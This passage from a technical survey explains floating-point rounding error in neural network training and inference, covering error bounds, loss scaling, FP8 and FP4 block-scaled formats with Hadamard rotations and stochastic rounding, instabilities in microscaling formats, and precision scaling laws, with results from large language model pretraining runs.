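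The same was true of two networks that the team trained to about 90% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Their weights settled near a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, as the fourth bound assumes. One network used convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image. Its backward error was about ten times smaller than the fully connected network's, but its forward error was similar, so its condition number was about ten times larger.

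The term $q/\kappa_\phi$ becomes large where an activation function levels off. At an input of 5, tanh has a condition number of about 0.0009, and the term exceeds 2,000. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore recommend extra precision for activation functions in such regions. The argument for this is weak if only the forward pass matters, because the computed tanh is still within $2u$ of the exact value. The backward error is large only because the weights would have to change a lot to alter the output of such a flat function even slightly.

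### Choosing precision neuron by neuron

A componentwise analysis, which bounds each neuron's error separately, can show which dot products need higher precision. El Arar and colleagues compute every layer in FP8 first, then estimate each neuron's condition number from the result. They recompute in FP16 only the neurons whose estimate exceeds a tolerance.

Computing an exact condition number would take as much work as a second matrix product, because it requires summing the absolute values of all the terms in the dot product. This sum varies much less from neuron to neuron than the dot product does, so the algorithm treats it as a constant. It can then estimate the condition number using only numbers that the FP8 pass has already produced.

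El Arar and colleagues tested the method on networks of three, five and eight layers that classify images of digits and clothing. With ReLU, between 77% and 90% of the condition numbers were zero, because most dot products were negative. The algorithm never recomputed more than a quarter of the dot products, and with a strict enough tolerance it was as accurate as running the whole network in FP16. If FP8 runs twice as fast as FP16, the method takes at most 75% as long as a full FP16 pass. With tanh, recomputing about 30% of the dot products saved 20% of the computing time but did not reach FP16 accuracy. These savings were estimated using a model of computing time and simulated FP8 arithmetic, not measured on a chip. Recomputing scattered neurons may be less efficient on hardware built for large, regular matrix products.

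### Normalisation and residual connections

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which alternates two kinds of block. An attention block combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward block processes each token separately. In most recent models, each block reads a normalised copy of its input and adds its output to the original:

$$x_m = x_{m-1} + F_m\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_{m-1})\big).$$

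The addition is the residual connection, and the running total $x_m$ is the residual stream. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives error bounds for each part of this architecture and for the whole forward pass.

Normalisation keeps the input of every block at a similar size. RMSNorm, common in recent models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If all gains are equal, it does not magnify the relative error of the vector as a whole. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, which can cause cancellation. If the entries have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, the subtraction can magnify the relative error a hundredfold.

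The comparison between RMSNorm and LayerNorm is less clear when the vector has a massive outlier, an entry far larger than the rest, as is typical of trained language models. Take a vector of 4,096 entries in which one is 1 and the others are 1/64. RMSNorm can magnify errors about 32-fold relative to the largest entry, while LayerNorm can magnify them only twofold. If each error is instead measured relative to its own entry, the factors are about 2 for RMSNorm and 130 for LayerNorm. RMSNorm also has the clear advantage that its own rounding errors stay small relative to every output entry, whatever the input.

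The residual connection changes how errors build up. Let $E_m$ be the largest absolute error after block $m$ and $r_m$ a bound on the new rounding error in that block. If the stream grows at least in proportion to $m^{\upsilon}$, with $\upsilon$ between 0 and 1, Budzinskiy and colleagues obtain

$$E_m \le \Big(1+\frac{\chi}{m^{\upsilon}}\Big)E_{m-1} + r_m,$$

where $\chi$ depends on the size of the weights. The 1 comes from the residual connection, which carries old errors forward unchanged. The other term is the part of the error that passes through the block. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so the larger the stream, the less a given absolute error disturbs the block. For 96 blocks and $\chi=0.5$, an error in the input can grow by the following factors.

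| Growth of the residual stream | Largest magnification after 96 blocks |
|---|---|
| None ($\upsilon=0$) | $8\times10^{16}$ |
| Like $\sqrt m$ ($\upsilon=0.5$) | about 5,000 |
| Like $m$ ($\upsilon=1$) | about 11 |

Growth like $\sqrt m$ is typical early in training, and dividing $\chi$ by the square root of the number of blocks then limits the bound's growth. OpenAI introduced a corresponding rule for the initial weights with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and most later models follow it.

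When the entries of the residual stream are large and stored in 16 bits, absorption can erase what a block adds to them. Rounding can also enlarge a contribution. In BF16, adding 1.1 to an entry of 300 gives 302, so the contribution becomes 2. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a proof that rounding to nearest can at most double a contribution.

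Long inputs usually cause less rounding error than the worst case. The softmax in attention sums one term per token, and with a million tokens the worst-case error of that sum in FP32 is about 6%. In trained models, though, a few tokens usually receive nearly all the probability. Absorption drops most of the other terms, which are too small to matter. Budzinskiy and colleagues estimate that if 100 of a million tokens matter, the error is around $140u$, or 0.0008%.

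The bound for the whole transformer is far too large to predict actual errors. The team compared GPT-2 XL in FP32 with an FP64 version on 100 text sequences of 1,024 tokens. They call the bound "practically vacuous" because the weights made $\chi$ so large. With random initial weights, the error grew more slowly than exponentially, as predicted, but more slowly than the bound too. With trained weights, it grew exponentially at a slow rate, which they attribute to weights that vary in size with depth.

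A more specific prediction was that multiplying the last weight matrix of every block by a constant would leave the relative error unchanged if the stream grew by the same factor. This did better, holding for the random weights but failing for the trained weights between factors of 2 and 5, where the stream's behaviour changed.

Some operations in a transformer are more sensitive to reduced precision than others. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) simulates a small GPT-2 with 4 to 11 significand bits and measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Reducing only the two main matrix products inside attention to 4 bits raised perplexity from 62.5 to 65.9 under round to nearest. The last matrix product of the feedforward block, which sums 3,072 terms and feeds the residual stream, was much more sensitive. At 4 bits, stochastic rounding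 there gave a perplexity almost 1,500 lower than round to nearest, which is consistent with absorption in long sums.

When every operation had the same precision, round to nearest was better than stochastic rounding at all eight settings. The best results came from using stochastic rounding in the products that feed the residual stream and round to nearest elsewhere. *LAMP* (2026) applies selective high-precision accumulation to transformers, and *LampAttention* (2026) adapts it to a fast attention algorithm.

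### Error in the gradient

The backward pass is another chain of matrix products, so errors can grow along it in the same way. Before a layer computes its two products, it multiplies the incoming gradient, entry by entry, by the activation function's derivative $\phi'(v_i)$. Forward-pass errors in $v_i$ and the stored inputs $h_{i-1}$ therefore also enter the gradient.

A forward error too small to matter for the output can cause a large error in the gradient. Programs usually compute the derivative of tanh from its stored output, as $1-h^2$. For an input of 3, the output in BF16 is 0.99609, an error of only 0.1%. The derivative computed from it is 0.0078 instead of 0.0099, an error of 21% caused by cancellation in the subtraction. For inputs above about 3.47, BF16 rounds the output to 1, so the computed derivative is zero and no gradient passes through the neuron. These gradient errors are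 a better reason for Beuzeville and colleagues' advice on activation functions than the forward error is.

Rounding a ReLU's input either leaves its derivative unchanged or switches it between 0 and 1. If rounding turns an input of 0.001 into −0.001, the output changes by only 0.001, but the derivative changes from 1 to 0. The neuron then contributes nothing to the gradient for that training example.

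Residual connections also help in the backward pass. The derivative of $x+F(x)$ is the identity plus the derivative of $F$, so part of the gradient reaches the early blocks without passing through any weight matrix.

Without such a path, cancellation can make a gradient useless even in a small network. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (Karner, Kazeev and Petersen, 2023) gives an example with two neurons per layer. Each layer multiplies both neurons' values by $a>1$, and the last layer subtracts one from the other so that the exact output equals the input. After $L$ layers, the two values being subtracted are about $a^L$ times larger than their difference. A relative error of $u$ in one weight therefore causes a relative error of about $a^Lu$ in the result. With $a=2$, all accuracy is lost after 8 layers in BF16, 24 in FP32 and 53 in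 FP64.

A network with wider layers needs fewer of them for the same effect. By the paper's general condition, a network with 8 layers of 65 neurons and weights of size 1 to 16 can have a relative error of 100% in FP64. All these networks are linear on the inputs considered, so running one in reverse gives a network whose gradient is just as inaccurate. The weights were chosen to cause this failure, and the example does not show that training would produce them.

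### Networks with very many linear pieces

The main theorem of Karner and colleagues concerns ordinary training, in which each layer adds only a small error to the gradient. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. For example, two ReLU neurons can form a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each additional layer that applies this function doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers produce 1,024. Many proofs that deep networks can approximate smooth functions efficiently rely on such constructions.

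Such constructions need precisely chosen biases, the constants a layer adds before the activation. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h(x)-b)$ creates a new breakpoint wherever $h$ crosses the level $b$. Let $V$ be the total distance $h$ travels up and down along a line of inputs. If rounding noise spreads $b$ evenly over an interval of width $w$, the average number of crossings is at most $V/w$. A function with bounded slope therefore cannot cross most levels in that interval many times.

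The proof treats rounding errors in the gradient as random noise and makes two further assumptions:

- The bias updates are either zero or, for most neurons, not too small. Formally, the average of the reciprocals of the nonzero updates grows at most polynomially with the width of the network. A neuron whose output is zero for all inputs also has to stay that way after the update.
- The slope of every neuron's input with respect to the network's input stays below a fixed constant.

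The first assumption keeps $w$ from becoming too small, since the noise is proportional to the update, and the second limits $V$. Under these assumptions, the expected number of pieces after one noisy step is at most linear in the number of layers, polynomial in the number of neurons and inversely proportional to the noise level. A second theorem covers whole training runs. At each iteration, with probability one half, the number of pieces along a given line has grown at most polynomially with the number of steps, and almost linearly in practice.

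The practical effect is modest. Karner and colleagues found that trained networks had far fewer pieces than the bound allows, and that lowering the precision reduced the number less than the theorem might suggest. When a network started with very many pieces, training removed them, and removed them faster at lower precision. They conclude that rounding is one obstacle to learning functions with many pieces, but probably not the only one. Their result does not settle whether training can reach the same accuracy with a different kind of network.

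### The derivative of ReLU at zero

ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no derivative there. Automatic differentiation, the software method that applies the chain rule one operation at a time, still has to return a value there. Beuzeville and colleagues give zero as the typical choice.

In exact arithmetic, the choice of derivative at the kink rarely matters, because a continuously distributed random input has probability zero of landing exactly there. This argument fails in floating-point arithmetic, which has only finitely many numbers. Suppose a matrix product is equally likely to be any representable number from 0.5 up to 1, and the program adds a bias of −0.75. BF16 has 128 numbers in that range, FP16 has 1,024 and FP32 has about 8.4 million. A million such additions should give about 7,800 exact zeros in BF16, about 980 in FP16 and usually none in FP32. Adding the bias in the FP32 accumulator,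 before rounding to 16 bits, avoids most of these zeros.

At an exact zero, automatic differentiation can be wrong even if the function as a whole is smooth. The function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

equals $x$ everywhere, so its derivative is 1. If the software uses $s$ as the derivative of ReLU at zero, the chain rule gives $2s$ at $x=0$. The usual choice of 0 gives a derivative of 0, a choice of 1 gives 2, and only $s=1/2$ gives the right answer. That value is no general remedy, because other combinations of ReLUs would need a different one.

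Trainable biases change the example. If each ReLU has its own bias, as in

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+b_2),$$

and all three variables are zero, the function has a kink in $b_1$ and another in $b_2$. It then has no gradient at that point for the software to get wrong. The choice of $s$ still affects training, because it determines whether a neuron at exactly zero receives an update. Most recent language models avoid the question by using smooth activation functions, which have a derivative everywhere.

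## Scaling values to fit sixteen, eight and four bits

Rounding a number to a short format loses little accuracy as long as the number lies within the format's range. Gradients are often too small for that range. They pass back from the loss through many layers and can end up far smaller than the weights they update. For example, FP16 stores a gradient of $2\times10^{-8}$ as zero because it is less than half the smallest positive FP16 number.

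If the program first multiplies the gradient by 1,024, the result is $2.048\times10^{-5}$, which is within FP16's range. Dividing the stored value by 1,024 in FP32 then gives $2.002\times10^{-8}$, an error of only 0.12%. Every gradient is proportional to the loss, so the program can scale them all by multiplying the loss by 1,024 before the backward pass, a technique called loss scaling. The factor is normally a power of two, which changes only the exponents and adds no rounding error of its own.

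### Choosing the loss scale

The main early evidence for loss scaling comes from *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017). One of its tests used an object detector, Multibox SSD, whose gradients left much of FP16's range unused while many fell below its lower end. Training in FP16 diverged without scaling. With the loss multiplied by 8, the detector scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in FP32. Among the gradients too small for FP16, a factor of 8 makes only those between $2^{-27}$ and $2^{-24}$ large enough to represent, so these must have mattered, while smaller ones did not. The language model bigLSTM diverged after 300,000 steps without scaling and matched FP32 with a factor of 128. Six image classifiers needed no scaling.

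The team chose these constants by hand and suggested automating the choice. *Unit Scaling* (2023) credits the automatic version to Kuchaiev and colleagues in 2018. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the procedure in essentially these steps:

1. Multiply the loss by a scale $S$, for example $2^{15}$.
2. Compute the gradients in FP16.
3. Divide them by $S$. This has to happen in FP32, or the small ones underflow again.
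4. If any gradient is infinite or NaN, skip the weight update and reduce $S$, usually by half.
5. Otherwise, update the weights. After a set number of steps in a row without overflow, increase $S$, usually by doubling it.

The procedure keeps $S$ close to the largest value that doesn't cause overflow, though this means occasionally skipping a step. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), which argues for using FP16 in reinforcement learning, the main training frameworks all include dynamic loss scaling, and enabling it takes at most a few lines of code.

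A single scaling factor can't suit every layer if gradient sizes differ enough between layers. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient of the first layer underflows without scaling, and they don't all become nonzero until the scale reaches $2^{28}$. At that scale, any gradient above 0.00024 overflows. *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) addresses this problem with a separate scale for each layer.

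### BF16, and Adam's epsilon

BF16 does not need loss scaling because it has the range of FP32, which extends far below any gradient that matters. But its unit roundoff is eight times that of FP16. BF16 stores $2\times10^{-8}$ with an error of 0.12%, while FP16 with a loss scale of 65,536 stores it with an error of 0.03%. FP16 has this advantage only if scaling lifts the gradient out of the subnormal range. With the scale of 1,024 used above, the gradient is still subnormal, and FP16 is no more accurate than BF16.

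Loss scaling doesn't protect the optimiser, which works with gradients at their original size. In FP16, Adam's squared gradients can still underflow, and the $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ meant to keep the divisor $\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon$ above zero rounds to zero.

Suppose the first gradient for a weight is 0.001. In exact arithmetic, $v=0.001\times0.001^2=10^{-9}$. Correcting for $v$ having started at zero gives $\hat v=10^{-6}$, whose square root is 0.001, so Adam divides 0.001 by 0.001 and moves the weight by one learning rate. In FP16, both $v$ and $\varepsilon$ round to zero, so the quotient is infinite. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-7}$ avoids the infinity, but the quotient is then about 8,400 instead of 1. The usual remedy is to run the optimiser in FP32. Optimisers that store their averages in fewer bits need scale factors for those averages as well.

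### From one scale per tensor to one per block

Eight-bit formats cover a much narrower range than FP16. The largest FP16 number is about a trillion times the smallest positive one, but in the E4M3 version of FP8 the ratio is only about 229,000. FP8 training therefore gives each tensor, meaning an array such as a weight matrix or a layer's activations, its own scale factor. The program finds the largest magnitude in the tensor, scales all entries so that this magnitude becomes 448, E4M3's maximum, and stores the factor to undo the scaling later.

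*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) describes the compromises that FP8 training required. Earlier FP8 systems used E4M3 for weights and activations but E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Meta's Llama 4, both trained with FP8, kept a few transformer blocks in higher precision.

A single scale per tensor is vulnerable to outliers, because one very large entry determines the scale for all the others. In E4M3, everything smaller than about 1/459,000 of the largest entry becomes zero, which rarely matters. In FP4 the cutoff is 1/24, because the largest value is 6 and anything up to 0.25 rounds to zero. One outlier in a 4-bit tensor could therefore cause nearly all the other entries to round to zero.

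Block scaling limits rounding error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. The microscaling (MX) formats, which an Open Compute Project working group standardised, use blocks of 32 numbers, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16.

| Layout | Format of each number | Numbers sharing a scale | Scale | Bits per number, with scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-scaled FP8, as in DeepSeek-V3 | E4M3 | 1×128 for activations and gradients, 128×128 for weights | FP32 | 8.25 for activations and gradients, 8.002 for weights |
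| MXFP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | 32 | power of two, 8 bits | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | power of two, 8 bits | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | E4M3, plus one FP32 scale per tensor | 4.5 |

Smaller blocks also change which element format is best. Within a block of 32 neighbouring numbers, E4M3 usually has enough range even for gradients, so its extra significand bit helps more than E5M2's extra exponent bit. Mishra and colleagues found that E5M2 gradients made perplexity substantially worse in a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the weights). They saw no such difference in a model with 843 million parameters.

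NVFP4 needs two levels of scaling because E4M3 scales have a limited range of their own. Let $a_T$ be the largest magnitude in the tensor and $a_b$ the largest in a block. The tensor scale, the stored block scale and the 4-bit numbers are

$$s_T=\frac{a_T}{6\cdot 448},\qquad s_b=\mathrm{E4M3}\!\left(\frac{a_b}{6\,s_T}\right),\qquad q_i=\mathrm{FP4}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{s_b\,s_T}\right),$$

where E4M3 and FP4 stand for rounding to those formats. The largest entry of each block lands at or near 6, and the block with the tensor's largest entry gets the largest possible scale, 448. To recover a number, the hardware multiplies $q_i$ by both scales.

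MXFP4's scales can only be powers of two, which wastes some of FP4's few values. If the largest entry of a block is slightly above 3, the ideal scale is slightly above 0.5. Rounding the scale up to 1 leaves the scaled entry at about 3, so the FP4 values 4 and 6 go unused. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from NVIDIA, compares MXFP4 with NVFP4 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The final loss was about 2.5% above BF16's with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

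### One outlier among sixteen numbers

Even in a block of 16, one large value can make all the others round to zero. Suppose a block holds one 30 and fifteen 1s, and the tensor scale is 1. The block scale is $30/6=5$. Dividing by 5 turns the 30 into 6, which FP4 can represent, and each 1 into 0.2, which rounds to zero. The block's dot product with a vector of ones is then 30 instead of 45.

A rotation before rounding can prevent this. A Hadamard matrix $H$ of size 16 has entries of $\pm1/4$ arranged so that $HH^{\mathsf T}=I$. Applying it to both operands leaves the exact product unchanged:

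$$(AH)(H^{\mathsf T}B)=AB.$$

Rounding happens after the rotation has spread the outlier over the whole block. In the example, the rotated block contains one 11.25 and fifteen numbers equal to 7.25. The new scale is $11.25/6=1.875$, and the scaled numbers, 6 and about 3.87, round to 6 and 4. Undoing the scaling and the rotation gives one value of about 30.94 and fifteen of about 0.94. The small numbers stay nonzero, and the whole block sums to exactly 45.

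A fixed rotation can also create an outlier, for example by turning sixteen 1s into one 4 and fifteen zeros. Training systems therefore flip the signs of randomly chosen entries first, which makes this unlikely. Even then, rotation doesn't always help. If a block contains 30, a single 1 and fourteen zeros, the rotated entries have magnitudes of 7.75 and 7.25. Both magnitudes round to the same FP4 value, so the 1 is lost as before.

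Stochastic rounding avoids this loss on average by rounding 0.2 up to 0.5 with probability 0.4 and down to zero otherwise. Each of the fifteen 1s becomes either 2.5 or 0, with an average of 1, so the expected dot product is 45. A single result can be far off, but over thousands of tokens and training steps the errors largely cancel.

### Where each technique goes

A linear layer needs three matrix products in each training step, and they don't all benefit from the same treatment. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the following recipe, where $X$ is the activations, $W$ the weights and $G$ the incoming gradients.

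| Product | Operand | Block sharing a scale | Rotation | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, $XW$ | activations | 1×16 | no | to nearest |
| | weights | 16×16 | no | to nearest |
| Gradient for the previous layer, $GW^{\mathsf T}$ | gradients | 1×16 | no | stochastic |
| | weights | 16×16 | no | to nearest |
| Gradient for the weights, $X^{\mathsf T}G$ | activations | 1×16 | yes | to nearest |
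| | gradients | 1×16 | yes | stochastic |

The weights are scaled in square blocks because the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix. Hardware requires blocks to run along the direction in which it sums, which changes with the transpose. With 1×16 blocks, the two passes would round the same weights differently, and the backward pass would compute the gradient of a slightly different function from the one used in the forward pass. A 16×16 block has the same scale in both passes. Rotating the weights would cause a similar mismatch, so NVIDIA rotates only the operands of the weight gradient. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, rotating the inputs of the other two matrix products increased the loss.

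Only gradients get stochastic rounding, because it has a larger error per number than round to nearest. For values spread evenly between two FP4 neighbours, its mean squared error is twice as large. When NVIDIA applied stochastic rounding to weights or activations in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged. For gradients, the lack of bias is worth the extra noise, though the benefit can be small. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter model with an added correction for outliers had a loss 0.59% above BF16 with stochastic rounding and 0.66% above without it.

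In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) made several different choices. They used 1×16 blocks for weights too, rounding them again for the backward pass, and rotated the operands of both backward products in groups of 128. For gradients, they replaced stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which combines random rotations with a correction to each block's scale. MS-EDEN is unbiased and has a smaller error than stochastic rounding. For the other operands, they chose the better of two possible scales for each block. Together, the changes reduced the loss gap by 0.36 percentage points on a 30-billion-parameter model.

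Neither recipe makes FP4 safe for every layer. NVIDIA found the last few blocks of its networks especially sensitive and kept about 15% of the linear layers in BF16. Agrusa and colleagues did the same. When they put all layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training looked stable for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Recipes that proved weaker often led at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. So short tests can rule out a bad recipe, but they can't show that a recipe will work for a full training run.

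### Pretraining runs in FP8 and FP4

Lower precision saves the most computing time in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest FP4 run in the table below, which NVIDIA carried out. Several models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Format | Tokens | Gap |
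|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | FP8 | 14.8 trillion | under 0.25% vs BF16, measured on smaller models |
| Model of Mishra and colleagues | 8 billion | MXFP8, simulated | 15 trillion | under 0.5% in perplexity vs BF16 |
| Model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | under 1% vs FP8, rising to just over 1.5% at the end |
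| Nemotron-H, by Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | under 1.2% vs BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, by Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | under 0.81% vs BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | under 0.4% vs BF16 continuations |

The percentages refer to training or validation loss, except in the second row, which reports perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 0.5% difference in perplexity corresponds to a difference of 0.005 in the loss, or about 0.25% if the loss is 2. FP8 is therefore close to BF16 in both of its rows, while most FP4 gaps are several times larger.

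A gap in loss doesn't always lead to a gap in benchmark scores. The 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. It did slightly better in mathematics overall and about three points worse in coding. NVIDIA suspects the coding gap is noise in the evaluation.

NVIDIA measured the small loss gap of Nemotron 3 Ultra by taking copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and training each in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. It didn't train a second model of that size in BF16 from the start. The gap therefore measures how much the loss improves soon after a model switches from FP4 to BF16, which may be less than the improvement from using BF16 throughout. At the end of the third continuation the gap had fallen to 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so this figure is weak evidence about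 the effect of precision.

The run diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, came from absorption in BF16 rather than anything in FP4. NVIDIA had begun accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 to save time. The model also had two auxiliary parts that predict tokens further ahead, each with a weight of only 0.05 in the loss, and their contributions to the shared output layer's gradients were so small that rounding removed them during addition. NVIDIA fixed the problem by going back to an earlier copy of the model and accumulating in FP32 again.

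NVIDIA found no cause for the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching every tensor to BF16 didn't stop it. The company did stop it by restarting from a checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early, and it shortened the run to 20 trillion. The BF16 test shows that the divergence could happen without continued rounding to FP4, but 16 trillion tokens of FP4 training may still have brought the model to an unstable state.

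DeepSeek has been more cautious with FP4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek introduced FP4 only after pretraining, which apparently stayed in FP8. It then trained the model to work with 4-bit expert weights and a 4-bit version of the component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, so for now the 4-bit expert weights mainly save memory.

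Results also depend on implementation details that a format's name doesn't specify. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several versions of FP4 by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 160 billion tokens. The NVFP4 versions ended with losses between 0.87% and 2.88% above BF16, and an MXFP4 version, at 2.11%, beat three of them. One of those three had smaller errors than MXFP4 in all 288 comparisons of activation gradients but still ended with a slightly higher loss, at 2.24%. Each figure comes from a single batch, so the small differences may be noise, but a lower rounding error in one matrix product doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

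### Instability in microscaling formats

In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using simulated 6-bit and 8-bit MX formats and BF16. All the BF16 runs converged. Some of the MX runs, mainly of larger models trained for longer, diverged suddenly and never recovered. In these runs, the gradients usually began to grow well before the loss did.

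The team's main suspect is the learned gains of layer normalisation, which are often nearly equal. The MX specification suggests a rule for the block scale that for E4M3 amounts to

$$s_b=2^{\lfloor\log_2 a_b\rfloor-8}.$$

The scaling rule places the largest number in a block between 256 and 512, but the largest E4M3 value is 448, and the conversion clamps anything larger to 448. Su and colleagues give the example of a block of gains between 0.884 and 0.904. The rule multiplies them by 512, which gives values between 452 and 463, and these all become 448, or 0.875 in the original units. Every gain in the block is now the same and 1% to 3% too small, which can bias the gradient.

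Mishra and colleagues prevent clamping by rounding the scale up instead of down:

$$s_b=2^{\lceil\log_2(a_b/448)\rceil}.$$

In their tests on an 843-million-parameter model, this eliminated training problems that occurred with the suggested rule. It doesn't help the gains in the example, though, because the differences between them are too small for E4M3 with or without clamping. The gains now become values between 226 and 231, where E4M3 values are 16 apart, so they all round to 224, which again stands for 0.875.

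Experiments by Su and colleagues fit this reading. They took a small network that trained stably in FP32 but diverged in MXFP8 at around step 5,090, and changed its arithmetic partway through training. Raising the shared exponent by one, which avoids clamping, didn't prevent the divergence. Leaving the normalisation gains unrounded delayed it considerably. Switching to FP32, or rounding only in the forward pass, prevented it when done at step 4,500 but not at step 5,080. Rounding the gains is therefore part of the cause, and rounding the activations probably accounts for some of the rest.

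The evidence for a growing gradient bias is weaker. It comes from comparing the gradients of an MXFP8 run with those of an FP32 run that had the same starting weights and data. Training tended to diverge once the difference was about twice as large as the FP32 gradient. But the weights of the two runs also drift apart, so the difference partly reflects the different weights. Computing both gradients at the same weights would separate this effect from the bias.

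Language models trained stably when activations and normalisation used BF16, or when rounding happened only in the forward pass. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, the loss stayed within 0.002 of the full-BF16 loss. Both changes give up much of the speed expected from 8-bit training. NVIDIA's recipes instead keep normalisation in higher precision and round only the inputs to matrix products in linear layers, which avoids the problem with the normalisation gains and loses little speed.

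### Precision scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They trained 465 language models with 3 to 16 bits and treated low precision as a loss of parameters:

$$L = A\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}+E,$$

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=N\,(1-e^{-P_w/\gamma_w})(1-e^{-P_a/\gamma_a})(1-e^{-P_{kv}/\gamma_{kv}}).$$

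Here $P_w$, $P_a$ and $P_{kv}$ are the numbers of bits used for weights, activations and the stored keys and values of attention. The other constants are fitted to the experiments, and each $\gamma$ expresses how sensitive the corresponding part of the model is to rounding.

The formula implies a best precision. Suppose all three parts use $P$ bits with the same $\gamma$, and the cost of training is proportional to $N\times D\times P$. For a fixed cost and number of tokens, halving $P$ pays for twice as many parameters, so the best $P$ maximises

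$$\frac{(1-e^{-P/\gamma})^3}{P}.$$

The optimal precision is $P\approx1.9\,\gamma$, whatever the budget. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Setting $\gamma=4$ roughly reproduces both conclusions. The optimum is then 7.6 bits, and the effective share of the parameters is 95% at 16 bits, 65% at 8 bits and 25% at 4 bits.

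Later results are more favourable to 4 bits. *QuEST* (2025) uses a better rounding method, fits a separate effective share for each precision, and finds an optimum around 4 bits. Language models' sensitivity to precision therefore depends partly on the rounding method.

The FP4 runs also showed a smaller increase in loss than an effective share of 25% would imply. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for the original scaling law, that share would raise the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by about 5% over BF16. The measured increases for such models were 2.5% with MXFP4, 1.5% with NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe and under 1.2% with the recipe of Agrusa and colleagues. By the same rough calculation, an increase of 1.2% corresponds to an effective share of about two thirds. Part of the difference comes from the layers these runs kept in BF16, and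 part from block scaling, since Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats.

One prediction of the formula that has held up so far is that the gap in loss caused by rounding shrinks as models grow. Rounding multiplies the first term of the loss by a constant, and that term is smaller in larger models. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fits curves to models of 10 to 324 million parameters and finds that the gap between FP4 and BF16 decreases with compute. The paper also tests a 4-bit format with evenly spaced values, which stays closer to BF16 than the usual E2M1 in models of up to 124 billion parameters.

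The formula has no term for divergence. Kumar and colleagues rounded only in the forward pass, so their experiments couldn't capture the effects of biased gradients. The formula also assumes that the compute needed falls in proportion to the number of bits, although Kumar and colleagues note that the actual reduction is smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training was about 20% faster overall with NVFP4 than with BF16, even though the chips' peak speed is at least four times higher for FP4 products than for BF16 products.

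In NVIDIA's comparison, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close a gap of one percentage point. If the same rate applies to the gap between NVFP4 and BF16, a model that ends 1% behind would need more time for the extra tokens than a 20% speedup saves. Larger models may have a bigger speedup and a smaller gap.

Finishing in higher precision can close much of the gap. NVIDIA switched the forward pass of its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, and the gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. Only about 6% of the run's total computation used the higher precision. The Dory team trained in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens, then in BF16 up to 6 trillion. Its model completed the NVFP4 phase with no exemption for the first or last layers, although other networks had diverged without one. The model's unusual, heavily normalised architecture may be the reason.

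## Weight updates lost to rounding

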